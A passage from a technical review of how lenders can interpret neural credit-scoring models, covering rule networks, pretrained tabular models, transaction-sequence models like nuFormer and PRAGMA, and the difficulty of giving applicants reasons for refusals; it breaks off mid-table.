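Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, trained a network whose hidden units are if-then rules. They first turned each input into yes-or-no conditions. A hidden unit then multiplies together one term for each condition:

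1 − *w*(1 − *x*)

Here *x* is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false, and *w* is 1 if the unit uses the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The term equals *x* for a condition the unit uses and is always 1 for any other, so unused conditions have no effect. The unit's activation is therefore 1 only when every condition it uses is true.

Training normally adjusts weights in small steps, which is impossible if they can only be 0 or 1. The method therefore keeps a second copy of the network with weights anywhere between 0 and 1, and rounds them to get the rules. For example, a rule gains a condition when a weight moves from 0.48 to 0.52, because the weight then rounds to 1 instead of 0. Each training step measures the error of the rules but uses the slopes of the second copy to adjust the weights.

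Each rule in this network is a hidden unit, so no one has to extract the rules or measure their fidelity. There may be many rules, though, because Chen, Wang and colleagues tried hidden layers of up to 256 units, with three such layers side by side, one each for loan details, credit history and personal details.

A rule and its first weight aren't enough to tell whether the rule helps or harms a borrower, because its effect also depends on the next layer. The paper interprets the rule "credit grade A" as favourable because its weight in the credit-history part is below 0.5. But that part has a weight of −0.70 in the final layer, so, taken at face value, a riskier result for credit history lowers the overall risk. Correlation between inputs may explain the negative weight, since the loan part includes the interest rate, which already reflects the borrower's history.

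The researchers suggest explaining a refusal by listing the adverse rules that the applicant met. They used the same idea to test Anchor, a tool that looks for conditions sufficient to produce a model's decision. For one borrower, Anchor returned a loan amount of at least 9.5 (apparently a logarithm, which would make it about $13,000). None of the rules that the borrower met involved the loan amount, so the researchers concluded that Anchor was wrong. But one of their published rules requires a loan amount below 9.2, which this borrower would fail. Failing a rule can change a score as much as meeting one, so the example doesn't prove that Anchor was wrong. It also suggests that a list of the rules an applicant met could leave out a real reason for the refusal.

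Additive networks make no attempt to give hidden units a meaning. Neural additive models, which Chen, Wang and colleagues mention as a related design, use a separate small network for each input and add up the results:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*u*) + *f*₂(*m*) + *f*₃(*a*)

A validator can ignore the hidden units inside *f*₁, because a graph of *f*₁ against utilisation shows everything that utilisation contributes. The curve can take any shape, unlike the straight line in a scorecard, but the basic version leaves out all interactions between inputs. Additive index models, which Wells Fargo has described for lending, replace each input with a weighted mix of inputs. This allows some interactions but brings back the problem of saying what each mix represents. Chen, Lin and colleagues also object that Wells Fargo's model is proprietary and doesn't seem to fix the direction of each input's effect.

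### Accuracy on the same data

The table compares the restricted networks with other models on the same data. All results are AUCs, with Equifax's converted from Gini coefficients using AUC = (1 + Gini)/2. The UK results are for people who applied later than those in the training data.

| Data and restricted network | Restricted network | Unrestricted network | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Scorecard or logistic regression |
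|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK prime, NeuroDecision | 0.782 | 0.777 | – | 0.779 |
| UK subprime, NeuroDecision | 0.652 | 0.655 | – | 0.664 |
| European personal loans, NeuroDecision | 0.711 | – | 0.712 | – |
| US home-equity credit lines, subscales | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Lending Club, rule network | 0.923 | – | 0.926 | – |

In every row, the people who developed or sold the restricted network also ran the test. The differences are mostly tiny. The clearest loss is on later UK subprime applicants, where NeuroDecision did worse than the existing scorecard, though Miller warns that these results may be unreliable. It had done better on other applicants from the same period as the training data, but a lender needs a model that works on future applicants. The scorecards also used far fewer inputs than the networks, 13 compared with 48 for subprime applicants.

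McBurnett and colleagues claim that every unconstrained network they have compared with NeuroDecision falls behind it within a few months of deployment, because the unconstrained network has fitted noise in the old data. The UK prime results support that explanation. The unconstrained network was the best model on the training data and the worst on later applicants. But it did slightly better than NeuroDecision on later subprime applicants, so Equifax's own tests seem to include an exception.

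The Lending Club result is weak evidence of how well the models would assess loan applications, because the inputs include the amount of the borrower's last payment, which a lender presumably learns only after making the loan. That probably explains why the AUC is so much higher than the 0.71 to 0.76 in Baesens and colleagues' benchmark. All the models had the same advantage, so the comparison with XGBoost still has some value. The comparison with a single decision tree, which scored 0.731, has less value because the tree's default settings let it grow until it fits noise.

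A test in Spain had more outside oversight. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports on a project with Sabadell, a large bank, under the supervision of the Bank of Spain, though Equifax still built and compared the models. The models predicted default within 12 months on consumer loans. Equifax measured each model's improvement over logistic regression on a later sample but doesn't name the measure it used.

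| Model | Improvement over logistic regression |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.5% |
| XGBoost with monotonic constraints | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | 2.0% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 1.3% |

Constraining the network did not reduce its gain here, while constraining XGBoost removed about a quarter of its gain. Equifax adds that NeuroDecision reduced the rate of refusals by 25% within the bank's risk appetite. It doesn't give the original rate, so this could mean a fall from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 3%.

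The evidence for FICO's sparse networks is weaker. The patent states that the networks can be simplified "without perceptible loss in predictive power" but reports no test. Nalborski's presentation doesn't report how the limit of three dominant units affects accuracy. In their 2019 presentation, Zoldi and Rahman claim that neural networks improved on a scorecard by about 15% for a home-equity portfolio and by less than 2% for the FICO Score. They measured this by KS, the largest gap between the shares of good and bad borrowers below any given score. These claims are about neural networks in general, so they don't isolate the effect on accuracy of limiting each unit to two inputs.

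### The dispute over readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the subscale model, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' version of the argument, a black box may be unnecessary if an explanation reflects it faithfully, and no one has reason to believe an explanation that doesn't.

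The first half of this dilemma overlooks that an explanation can be faithful to one decision and still fall far short of a replacement model. The three Shapley values for applicant A are exact for that applicant and baseline, but no lender could use them to score anyone else. The dilemma is a stronger objection to proxies, which are meant to describe the whole model.

Rudin's practical case doesn't depend on the dilemma. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe a consumer who is told that low credit usage is good and also that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. Both statements could be true of a readable model too, but with that model the consumer could look up the points and work out whether opening another account would help.

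Her co-authored paper also offers evidence that this transparency may not reduce accuracy in credit models. On the home-equity data, the subscale model had a slightly higher AUC than XGBoost and every neural network. How the inputs were prepared seems to have mattered more than which model was used. Sorting the inputs into bands raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.771 to 0.801 and that of a two-layer neural network from 0.750 to 0.800. A version of the restricted model with no subscales scored 0.805, so the hidden layer made the model easier to read but hardly more accurate.

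This is good evidence for similar datasets. Ten thousand records are few for a complex model, and the credit bureau had already condensed each person's history into 23 summary figures. About half the borrowers in the data defaulted, far more than in most lenders' portfolios. A complex model can add less when experts have already found most of the useful patterns before training. Equifax gives a similar explanation for the small gains at Sabadell, where the most important inputs had nearly linear relationships with default. It also reports that removing the hand-built features and business logic significantly improved the models' predictions.

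Supporters of complex models point to larger gains elsewhere. Garcia, in *Aplicaciones de la IA a la gestión de riesgo en entidades financieras*, quotes Bank of Spain research that found improvements of up to 20% in classifying defaults. That figure is the best case, and it compares complex models with traditional statistical models, not with readable machine learning. Equifax's *Summer of AI* (2019) claims a 25% improvement in KS at a large US bank, but from NeuroDecision combined with new data, which might have improved a scorecard almost as much.

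Settling the dispute would require someone independent to give a readable model and a complex one the same rich data and compare them on later applicants. This is difficult because all of these designs need inputs that a person can recognise, so raw card payments have to be summarised first. People who summarise them by hand may leave out the patterns that would have given the complex model its advantage. If another network summarises them, the lender also has to explain that network's hidden layers.

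## Hidden layers of pretrained models for tables

A lender can also use a network already trained on other tables. A tabular foundation model takes the new applicant's data and a table of the lender's past borrowers and their outcomes, then computes a probability of default in a single forward pass. The lender doesn't need to train the model or change its weights. The hidden layers compare the applicant with the past borrowers, which suggests that a lender could also explain a refusal by identifying the borrowers who contributed most to it.

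### How the model scores an applicant

Developers train most of these models on invented tables. A program randomly picks a procedure for generating data, such as a chain of causes and effects, and uses it to produce a table. It then hides the outcomes of some rows, and training adjusts the network to predict them from the rest of the table. After training on millions of these tables, the network can predict outcomes in a new table. Baesens and colleagues explain this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which the network's assumptions about likely patterns come from the invented tables and the lender's own table is the evidence. The predictions can be less accurate if real loans follow patterns that the invented tables lack.

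The comparison takes place in attention layers. An attention layer computes a weight for each past borrower and combines information from the borrowers in proportion to those weights. The usual formula is

weight of borrower *i* = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

Here *q* is a list of *d* numbers computed from the applicant, and *k*ᵢ is a list of the same length computed from borrower *i*. The weight is larger when the two lists are more closely aligned. The weights add up to 1. Training sets the constants used to compute both lists, so it determines which borrowers count as similar.

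Suppose a lender's table contains only four past borrowers, with these weights for applicant A (*u* = 0.9, *m* = 0.6, *a* = 0.4).

| Past borrower | *u* | *m* | *a* | Outcome | Weight for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Defaulted | 0.41 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Defaulted | 0.39 |
| R | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | Repaid | 0.10 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Repaid | 0.10 |

If the model used only the weights and outcomes, A's probability of default would be 0.41 + 0.39 = 0.80. Real models have many layers, with several sets of weights in each and further calculations in between.

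The models also differ in what they compare. TabPFNv2 keeps a separate representation for every cell of the table and alternates between comparing rows and comparing columns. TabICLv2 first compresses each row into one representation and then compares the rows. Mitra works on cells, like TabPFNv2, but keeps each borrower's outcome in a separate slot.

In an ordinary network, an applicant's activations depend only on the application and the trained parameters, but in a pretrained model for tables they also depend on the past borrowers in the table. If a lender adds last month's borrowers, every activation for the applicant may change, even without retraining. A label for a hidden unit would therefore have to remain accurate when the table changes.

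### Results on credit data

In the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, the three models closest behind TabPFN-3 were also pretrained: TabICLv2 (mean AUC 0.760), TabPFN-2.5 (0.757) and TabICL (0.753). All four did slightly better than CatBoost. Across 70 tests, five splits of each of 14 datasets, TabPFN-3 did best in 25, TabICLv2 in 21 and CatBoost in 4. But pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a good result, since TabPFNv2 ranked near the middle, and Mitra and the original TabPFN were among the weakest methods.

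The advantage was larger when data or defaults were scarce. The table shows mean AUCs from two further tests.

| Test | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 records | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 30,000 records | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.754 | – |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

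These tests may slightly favor the pretrained models because CatBoost ran on its default settings instead of tuned ones. Baesens and colleagues also created the small and low-default samples by removing records from large datasets, so a random 750 borrowers out of 100,000 may differ from the 750 borrowers of a new loan product.

TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, and TabICLv2 underestimated it on 13. Logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. If a lender loses 60% of the balance when a borrower defaults, TabPFN-3's average error understates the expected loss by about 0.85% of the amount lent. Recalibrating the predicted probabilities can correct this.

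Two features of the benchmark limit what a lender can conclude from it. It tested models on randomly chosen borrowers, not on later ones, so it doesn't show how well the models perform as conditions change. When a dataset had more than 99 inputs, the researchers compressed them into at most 99 mixtures before giving them to any model. A lender that did the same would have to trace each mixture back to its inputs before it could write a reason code.

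### Weighted votes and class averages

The benchmark measures the models' accuracy but doesn't explain how they achieve it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) at the bank Morgan Stanley looked for an explanation in TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. They used 49 public classification datasets, including German Credit and another on credit approval. They did not study TabPFN-3, which compresses rows as TabICL does, so their results for TabPFNv2 may not apply to it.

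TabPFNv2 has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Biloš and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the outcome. The probes' average accuracy was 0.47 at layer 8, no better than always guessing the most common class, and 0.78 at layer 9, where attention also became concentrated on a handful of rows.

They then tested whether a simple vote could reproduce the model's predictions. For each class, the vote adds up the layer-9 weights of the past cases in that class, as in the sum that gave A 0.80. It then averages the result over the layer's six sets of weights. The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own, and about 0.97 on each of the two credit datasets.

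Giving every past case the same weight at layer 9 reduced the model's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49. This shows that the layer's attention is necessary, but not that the vote is the whole calculation, since disabling other parts of the network also reduced accuracy to about the same level.

A validator who looked up the most heavily weighted borrowers could still go wrong, because the six sets of weights differ and the borrowers may not look similar in the original data. On German Credit, the vote from one set had a correlation of −0.43 with the model's probabilities, so a list of borrowers drawn from that set alone would be misleading. In the median dataset, distance between the original inputs explained only 17% of the variation in the layer-9 weights, while distance between representations at layer 8 explained 49%.

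TabICLv2 works differently. Biloš and colleagues averaged its final representations of the past cases in each class and assigned each new case to the class with the nearer average. Suppose the average defaulter is at (0.6, 0.7) and the average borrower who repaid is at (0.1, 0.2). An applicant at (0.5, 0.8) is 0.14 from the defaulters' average and 0.72 from the other, so the rule predicts default. The rule's accuracy was 0.854, compared with 0.864 for the full model.

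Each rule failed on the other model.

| Model | Full model's accuracy | Weighted vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 |

TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 made the same prediction in 93% of cases, even though their hidden layers differ. Much smaller networks can give identical scores from different hidden layers. A bank that replaced one model with the other would change few decisions, but any explanation based on the old model's hidden layers would no longer apply.

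### How faithful the rules are

Biloš and colleagues set four conditions for calling a rule faithful. Its probabilities must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or higher. Its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's. Its predictions must match the model's with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The rule must also still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts the rule mentions.

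They report that TabPFNv2's vote met the joint standard on 40 of the 49 datasets and that TabICLv2's class averages met it on 43. But their appendix shows that these counts cover only correlation and accuracy. Averaged over all 49 datasets, the vote's accuracy was 5.0 points below TabPFNv2's, which is outside their limit. Mitra's vote was also outside the limit, by a smaller margin.

Credit default is a favourable case for the vote because it has only two classes. The vote's correlation with TabPFNv2 averaged 0.93 on two-class problems and 0.80 on ten-class problems. Across all the datasets, the vote and the model still made different predictions in about 13% of cases, and TabICLv2 and its class averages did so in about 8%. A lender using either rule as a proxy would first have to count the refused applicants whom the rule would approve.

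Neither rule reproduces the probabilities well enough to explain a loan's price. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.04 for both models but 0.20 for TabPFNv2's vote and 0.46 for TabICLv2's class averages. A rule can therefore put an applicant on the right side of the cut-off while estimating the risk very differently than the model does.

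Biloš and colleagues caution that the rules describe the models' behavior, not their internal computation. The rules are still useful if they predict where a model will fail, so the researchers altered the data in ways that should make a model that relies on similarity less accurate. When they replaced each value with its rank in its column, so that incomes of $20,000, $21,000 and $200,000 became 1, 2 and 3, TabPFNv2 lost 8.0 points of accuracy and TabICLv2 lost 10.1. Mitra lost only 0.4, because it already converts inputs in a similar way. Reversing the recorded outcomes of the 15% most central cases lowered the three models' accuracy by between 2.8 and 3.7 points.

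The losses for TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 were both larger than those for an ordinary network trained on the same altered data, which supports the idea that the two models depend on similarity. The results are weaker evidence that one model votes and the other averages, since both lost about the same amount. A lender should check the recorded outcomes of its most typical borrowers, because errors there can affect many later decisions.

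The study also found that changing the order of the columns could shift accuracy on a dataset by up to 8 points, a dependence that neither rule would reveal. An applicant could in principle be on the wrong side of the cut-off because income came before utilisation in the table. Removing the parts of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 that record column position eliminated much of this dependence without lowering average accuracy. Mitra has no such parts, and its predictions don't depend on column order.

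### Intermediate results and spare layers

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) examined what else the layers contain by giving TabPFNv2 tables generated by simple arithmetic. In one table, the outcome was *a* × *b* + *c*. A linear probe could read the product *a* × *b* from the middle layers, with a sharp improvement at layer 6. The probe could read the final answer as early as layer 5, but the model's own output stage could not extract it until about layer 8.

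Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works through the calculation in order, multiplying before it adds. The probes alone can't establish that, because the model may not use the product to reach its answer, even if a probe can read it. The final answer was also readable slightly before the product was most readable, which is slightly at odds with this account.

Their least encouraging result for lenders came from tables of the form *αx* + *βy*, where *α* and *β* varied between tables. A probe trained on activations from many separate tables could not recover *α* and *β*. When the researchers merged the tables into one and added a column identifying each pair of *α* and *β*, the probe succeeded. They conclude that the model has no universal code for these quantities, and that even the successful probe may have detected which pair was in use instead of decoding the values.

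If credit tables behave the same way, a probe for the effect of income, for example, would need retraining whenever the lender replaced its table of past borrowers. However, the unsuccessful probe had to work from the activations of a whole table at once, while the successful one used a single row, so the difference in format may explain part of the failure. The experiment also does not show what happens after a much smaller change, such as adding a few hundred borrowers to a table of many thousands.

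*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) complicates the idea that the prediction forms at one particular layer. Balef and colleagues studied six pretrained models, including TabPFNv2, on binary tasks. They used synthetic tables to train a separate output stage for each layer, instead of a linear probe. With these output stages, all six models predicted well from early layers. The information that Biloš and colleagues' probe first found at layer 9 of TabPFNv2 may therefore be present earlier, in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

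Balef and colleagues also found that many layers perform overlapping work. To demonstrate this, they trained a model that applies a single layer repeatedly. It had 20% of the parameters of a six-layer model and performed about as well. A validator would have fewer parameters to study in such a model, although the activations would still change on every pass.

Overlap also makes it harder to interpret tests that disable part of a network. Biloš and colleagues found that making attention uniform in any one of TabICLv2's last twelve layers lowered average accuracy by at most about two points, but doing so in all twelve lowered it by 29 points. A validator who disabled the layers one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

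### Making the weighted average explicit

The weighted vote only approximates TabPFNv2. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, built a model, KernelICL, whose output is exactly such an average. They replaced the last stage of TabICL with

probability of default = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

*w*ᵢ = exp(−γ‖*h* − *h*ᵢ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−γ‖*h* − *h*ⱼ‖²)

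Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if borrower *i* defaulted and 0 otherwise, *h* is the applicant's representation, and *h*ᵢ is borrower *i*'s. A larger γ puts more weight on the nearest borrowers. The weights in the table of four borrowers come from this formula, with γ = 4 and the three inputs in place of the representations. P's squared distance from A is 0.01, so its weight before division by the total is exp(−0.04) = 0.96. R's squared distance is 0.36, which gives exp(−1.44) = 0.24.

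TabICL normally processes past borrowers and new applicants differently, so distances between their representations would mean little. KernelICL therefore runs the past borrowers through the network a second time, as if they were applicants. An applicant with the same figures as a past borrower then gets the same representation.

The change reduced accuracy only slightly. On 55 binary datasets, three versions of KernelICL averaged between 82.8% and 82.9%, compared with 83.05% for a single run of TabICL and 83.3% for the average of 32 runs.

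A weighted average is hard to inspect if it spreads over thousands of people. Miftachov and colleagues measure the spread by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ln *w*ᵢ)

Equal weights on five borrowers give a perplexity of 5, and A's four weights give 3.3. With γ tuned for accuracy, the average perplexity was about 29% of the number of past cases. It was 12% for a version that uses only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, weighted equally. For a lender with 10,000 past borrowers, each decision would effectively depend on between 1,200 and 2,900 of them. Limiting the neighbours to five made the list short enough to read but reduced accuracy to 81.3%.

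KernelICL's neighbours seem similar in relevant ways, at least in one medical example. On a diabetes dataset, its five nearest patients matched the new patient more closely than ordinary nearest neighbours did on glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors, but less closely on skin thickness and insulin. The result comes from only 154 test patients, but a lender could run the same check to see whether its model's neighbours match on missed payments or on something irrelevant.

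### Similar borrowers as a reason for refusal

A lender using KernelICL could truthfully write "you resemble these borrowers, who defaulted", since the weights on those borrowers produce the probability exactly. The lender still wouldn't be giving a reason. Applicant A resembles P on all three inputs, but recalculating the weights with different figures for A shows that some inputs matter more than others.

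| Change to A's application | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Missed payments from 0.6 to 0 | 0.36 |
| Utilisation from 0.9 to 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Shortness of history from 0.4 to 0 | 0.77 |

A and P have the same length of credit history, but it hardly affects the result because the borrowers who repaid have the same length of history too. An applicant who compared their file with P's might well pick the wrong reason for the result. US rules don't accept "you scored too low" as a reason in a notice, and "you resemble people who defaulted" would be hardly more specific.

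A deeper problem is that KernelICL makes only the last step readable. A large network still computes the representations, and it uses the past borrowers' outcomes to do so. It may therefore place an applicant close to defaulters because its earlier layers have already combined the inputs into something like a high risk score. In that case, the applicant's resemblance to defaulters reflects the score without explaining it.

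For the same reason, the weights don't show what would have happened without a particular borrower. If the lender deleted P from the small example, A's probability based on the remaining weights would be 0.66. In KernelICL, deleting P could also change everyone else's representation, so the lender would have to run the model again to find A's new probability.

Applicants would have trouble using this kind of explanation even if it were complete. A lender could not reasonably send them other people's credit files. It could describe those borrowers generally, as "people with high card balances and recent missed payments", but it would then have to choose which shared characteristics to mention. That is the original problem of finding the reasons for its decision.

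The list of nearest past borrowers is more useful to a loan officer or validator, who can open these borrowers' files. If four of the five had a discontinued type of loan, or if their recorded outcomes are wrong, the officer has grounds to question the refusal. An attribution would not reveal either problem, because it leaves out the past borrowers.

For an adverse action notice, the lender would still need an attribution for the whole model, which is feasible but slow. On a high-end graphics processor, TabPFNv2 can score about 18 altered applications a second when it processes them in batches, so a Shapley estimate based on 1,000 of them would take about a minute. Baesens and colleagues list as an open question whether attributions for these models stay stable when the table of past borrowers changes. If they don't, two identical applicants could get different reasons a day apart because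 the lender updated its table overnight. A lender can limit this by keeping the table fixed for a set period, and it needs to store each version so it can reproduce a refusal later.

A pretrained model can also be built to express its predictions in terms of the inputs. Miftachov and colleagues cite GAMformer, which produces the curves of an additive model in a single forward pass. A lender could rank the inputs' contributions to choose reason codes, but the model would miss interactions between inputs, as basic additive networks do.

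## Hidden layers that summarise a borrower's transactions

Some lenders now feed a network the individual payments in a customer's account, either alongside named attributes such as utilisation or in place of them. Traditionally, an analyst decides what to calculate from the account history, such as average spending over three months, and a model combines the results. The hidden layers of a transaction network instead learn to summarise a long list of payments as an embedding of several hundred numbers, which a later stage uses to predict default. Nobody defined these numbers, so they don't have the names that the lender normally uses to write reason codes.

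### How nuFormer turns payments into a score

The digital bank Nubank uses a network of this kind, called nuFormer, for credit decisions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the model.

The first step converts each transaction into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. One token records whether money came in or went out, another places the amount in one of 21 ranges, and three more give the month, the day of the month and the weekday. The remaining tokens spell out the description in words or parts of words. A payment to a pharmacy on Friday 13 March might become

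money out, amount range 9, March, 13, Friday, phar, macy

The exact amount is gone, so the network can't distinguish two payments in the same range by their size.

A transaction takes up 14 tokens on average, compared with about 55 if the bank wrote everything out as text. The network accepts 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 146 transactions. That covers 73 days for a customer who makes two payments a day, but only two weeks for one who makes ten. Frequent small purchases can therefore push an older missed bill out of the network's input. When Braithwaite and colleagues combined data from different products, adding a third source of transactions to the two most useful ones made predictions worse, which they attribute to competition for the limited space.

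The second step is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This step needs no records of who repaid their loans. If the next payment is to a pharmacy, training adjusts the network's constants so that it gives the token "phar" a higher probability. The hidden layers come to store whatever helps to predict future transactions, such as when a salary arrives or which shops someone visits.

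Each token's representation can depend only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's representation can reflect the whole list. nuFormer uses that last representation as the customer's embedding. In the larger, 330-million-parameter version, the embedding contains 1,024 numbers.

The last step, joint fusion, combines the embedding with 291 ordinary attributes, including credit bureau scores and hand-built measures of spending:

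probability of default = *F*(*h*, *g*(*x*))

Here *h* is the embedding, *x* is the list of attributes, *g* is a second network that compresses them, and *F* is the final set of layers. Training on repayment records adjusts *g*, *F* and the network that produces *h* together, so the embedding can specialise in information the attributes leave out.

### What the transactions add

Nubank's main test was to predict whether a customer who received a higher credit limit would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. The model trained on about 500 billion tokens. Its AUC was a relative 1.25% higher than that of boosted trees using only the attributes. Braithwaite and colleagues don't disclose the boosted trees' AUC. If it was 0.750, the model's would be 0.759, and the model would correctly rank about nine more in every thousand pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. When they trained the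 embedding separately and combined it with the attributes afterwards, the gain was 0.97%.

The improvement lasted through six months of later data, and Nubank has deployed the model to all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. After deployment, a "long-term surrogate metric" rose by 32%, but the researchers don't define it, so the offline result is easier to interpret.

Much of the model's accuracy still depends on inputs that a lender can name. In a smaller test on 10 million records, removing the transactions lowered the AUC by 0.96%, while removing the named attributes lowered it by 2.83%. This dependence may change, because the researchers found that they could drop 90% of the hand-built transaction attributes that the embedding had made redundant, without losing accuracy. Dropping them saves the bank work but moves information from named inputs into an embedding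 whose values have no names.

Nubank monitors the model by comparing recent inputs with those from the training period, field by field, and by tracking totals such as the number of transactions per customer. It also compares current records with saved snapshots, since a transaction's details can change later. Nubank found a serious fault this way, without interpreting a hidden layer. When customers prepaid "buy now, pay later" purchases, the timestamps of their transactions changed, which leaked information about the future into the data.

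None of these checks explains why a particular customer got a high risk score, and Braithwaite and colleagues describe no method for giving customers reasons. A US lender that used such a model to turn down a request for a higher credit limit would need such a method, because the refusal counts as adverse action.

### Revolut's and Visa's models

Other financial companies have built similar networks, but not all of them are for lending.

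| Model | Training data | Credit task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuFormer (Nubank) | About 500 billion tokens of transactions | Default after a limit increase | Offline tests and deployment |
| PRAGMA (Revolut) | 24 billion events from 26 million users | Default within 12 months | Offline tests |
| TransactionGPT (Visa) | Billions of card payments | None among its three main evaluations | Offline tests, mainly on unusual payments and next purchases |

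*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Revolut model trained on events that include payments, trades, messages from the company and the screens a customer opens in the app. The model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the events before and after them, rather than to predict the next token. The same pretrained network is then used for six tasks, including credit scoring, fraud detection and product recommendations.

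On credit scoring, the largest version of PRAGMA had an AUC 12.4% higher than Revolut's existing model and an area under the precision-recall curve 130.2% higher. The second measure summarises what share of flagged borrowers default as the lender flags more and more people. It starts from a low base when few borrowers default, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.115, for example, would be a gain of 130%. Revolut doesn't publish the absolute figures for either measure. PRAGMA's gains can't be compared directly with nuFormer's, because the two companies started from different baselines and predicted different outcomes.

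At Revolut, Ostroukhov and colleagues also froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to its embeddings. They report that adapting the network itself to credit scoring improved the AUC by only 1.5% over this. The logistic regression was therefore about 10.7% better than the existing model. It is a kind of scorecard, but its inputs are a thousand or more unnamed numbers, so a validator who read every line would still not learn what counted against a borrower.

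*TransactionGPT* (2025) evaluates a Visa model on detecting anomalous transactions and on predicting the next restaurant a cardholder will visit and the category of the next merchant. It reports a 22.5% improvement over Visa's production system at detecting anomalies, on a measure the company keeps confidential. Visa's other payment model, described in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), is also for detecting abnormal behaviour and making recommendations. These results show that such networks can learn a great deal from card payments, but they are not evidence about predicting default. *CADENCE* (2026) is closer to lending, since it forecasts a business's next transactions to help a lender judge the business's cash flow.

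### Why the reasons are harder to find

The attribution methods for ordinary inputs also work on tokens in principle. For a customer with 146 transactions, they would divide the score into about 2,000 shares. One share might belong to "Friday" and another to "amount range 9", and neither is a reason an applicant could check or act on.

Adding up the attribution shares for each transaction helps only a little, because the warning sign may be a pattern across several payments. Suppose a customer's salary arrives on the 1st of March, the 6th of April and the 12th of May. Each payment looks normal on its own, but the growing delay signals risk. An attribution would have to divide that risk among the date tokens of all three payments. A lender that reported the largest share might then tell the customer that a salary payment had counted against them.

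The embedding is no better a source of reasons. A lender can calculate that number 412 of the embedding's 1,024 numbers added 0.3 to the score, but it can't give "number 412" as a reason in a letter to the borrower. That number may also represent something else after the model is retrained.

Joint fusion adds a further problem because some of the named attributes summarise transactions that are also in the token list. If a customer has paid four overdraft fees, the fees appear in the token list and may also be counted in an attribute such as "overdraft fees in the last three months". As with other correlated inputs, the lender has to add the two shares of the score together before ranking the reasons.

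### Traces of neighbourhood, health and religion

A transaction history reveals things that a lender would never ask about on a loan application, and the clearest evidence concerns location. Visa trained one version of TransactionGPT on sequences of restaurant payments, without data on the restaurants' locations. The researchers then checked the location of the restaurant it predicted next.

| | Correct postcode (zip code) | Correct city | Correct state |
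|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction | 28% | 42% | 84% |
| Any of the top ten | 60% | 69% | 91% |

The network learned where restaurants were from the order in which people ate at them. Someone who eats at one restaurant in Los Angeles will probably eat at another nearby, so training gives the two restaurants similar embeddings. When the researchers plotted these embeddings, restaurants in Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York formed separate clusters, as did those in major airports. The test did not involve borrowers' homes or credit scores. It shows that a network can reconstruct location after a company has removed it from the data, but a lender would have to test whether its own model does this and whether the score depends on it.

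A company can also add this kind of information on purpose. In *Enhancing Foundation Models in Transaction Understanding with LLM-based Sentence Embeddings*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models at Visa to give merchants and places more informative starting embeddings. They also added economic indicators and demographic information to the location data. This may do little harm in their model, which predicts purchases and detects anomalies, but a lender that copied the method would build an area's demographics into its credit model.

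Health and religion could leave traces in the same way. A payment description may name a dialysis clinic or a mosque, and someone who pays either one every Friday will probably do so next Friday. This pattern helps predict the next token, so pretraining favours storing it even if it has nothing to do with default. Later training on repayment records may leave it in the embedding, where the final layers could use it.

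Leaving out the descriptions would remove the most obvious source of these traces, but it would probably make the model less accurate. When Ostroukhov and colleagues improved how PRAGMA processes text, its AUC on credit scoring rose by 2.8% and its precision-recall measure by 16.1%. Descriptions evidently contain information about credit risk, which may include less innocuous details than an employer's name.

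### Grouping, deleting and probing transactions

One way to explain a score in terms of transactions is to design the network so that the score divides exactly among them. *TRACK* (2026) does this for detecting money laundering. The network computes an embedding for every transaction, then keeps only the largest value at each position across all the transactions. After a further processing step, it calculates the account's score as a weighted sum of the results.

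This small example shows how the division works but leaves out the further step. Each transaction has two numbers, and the weights are 1.5 and −1.

| Transaction | First number | Second number | Contribution to the score |
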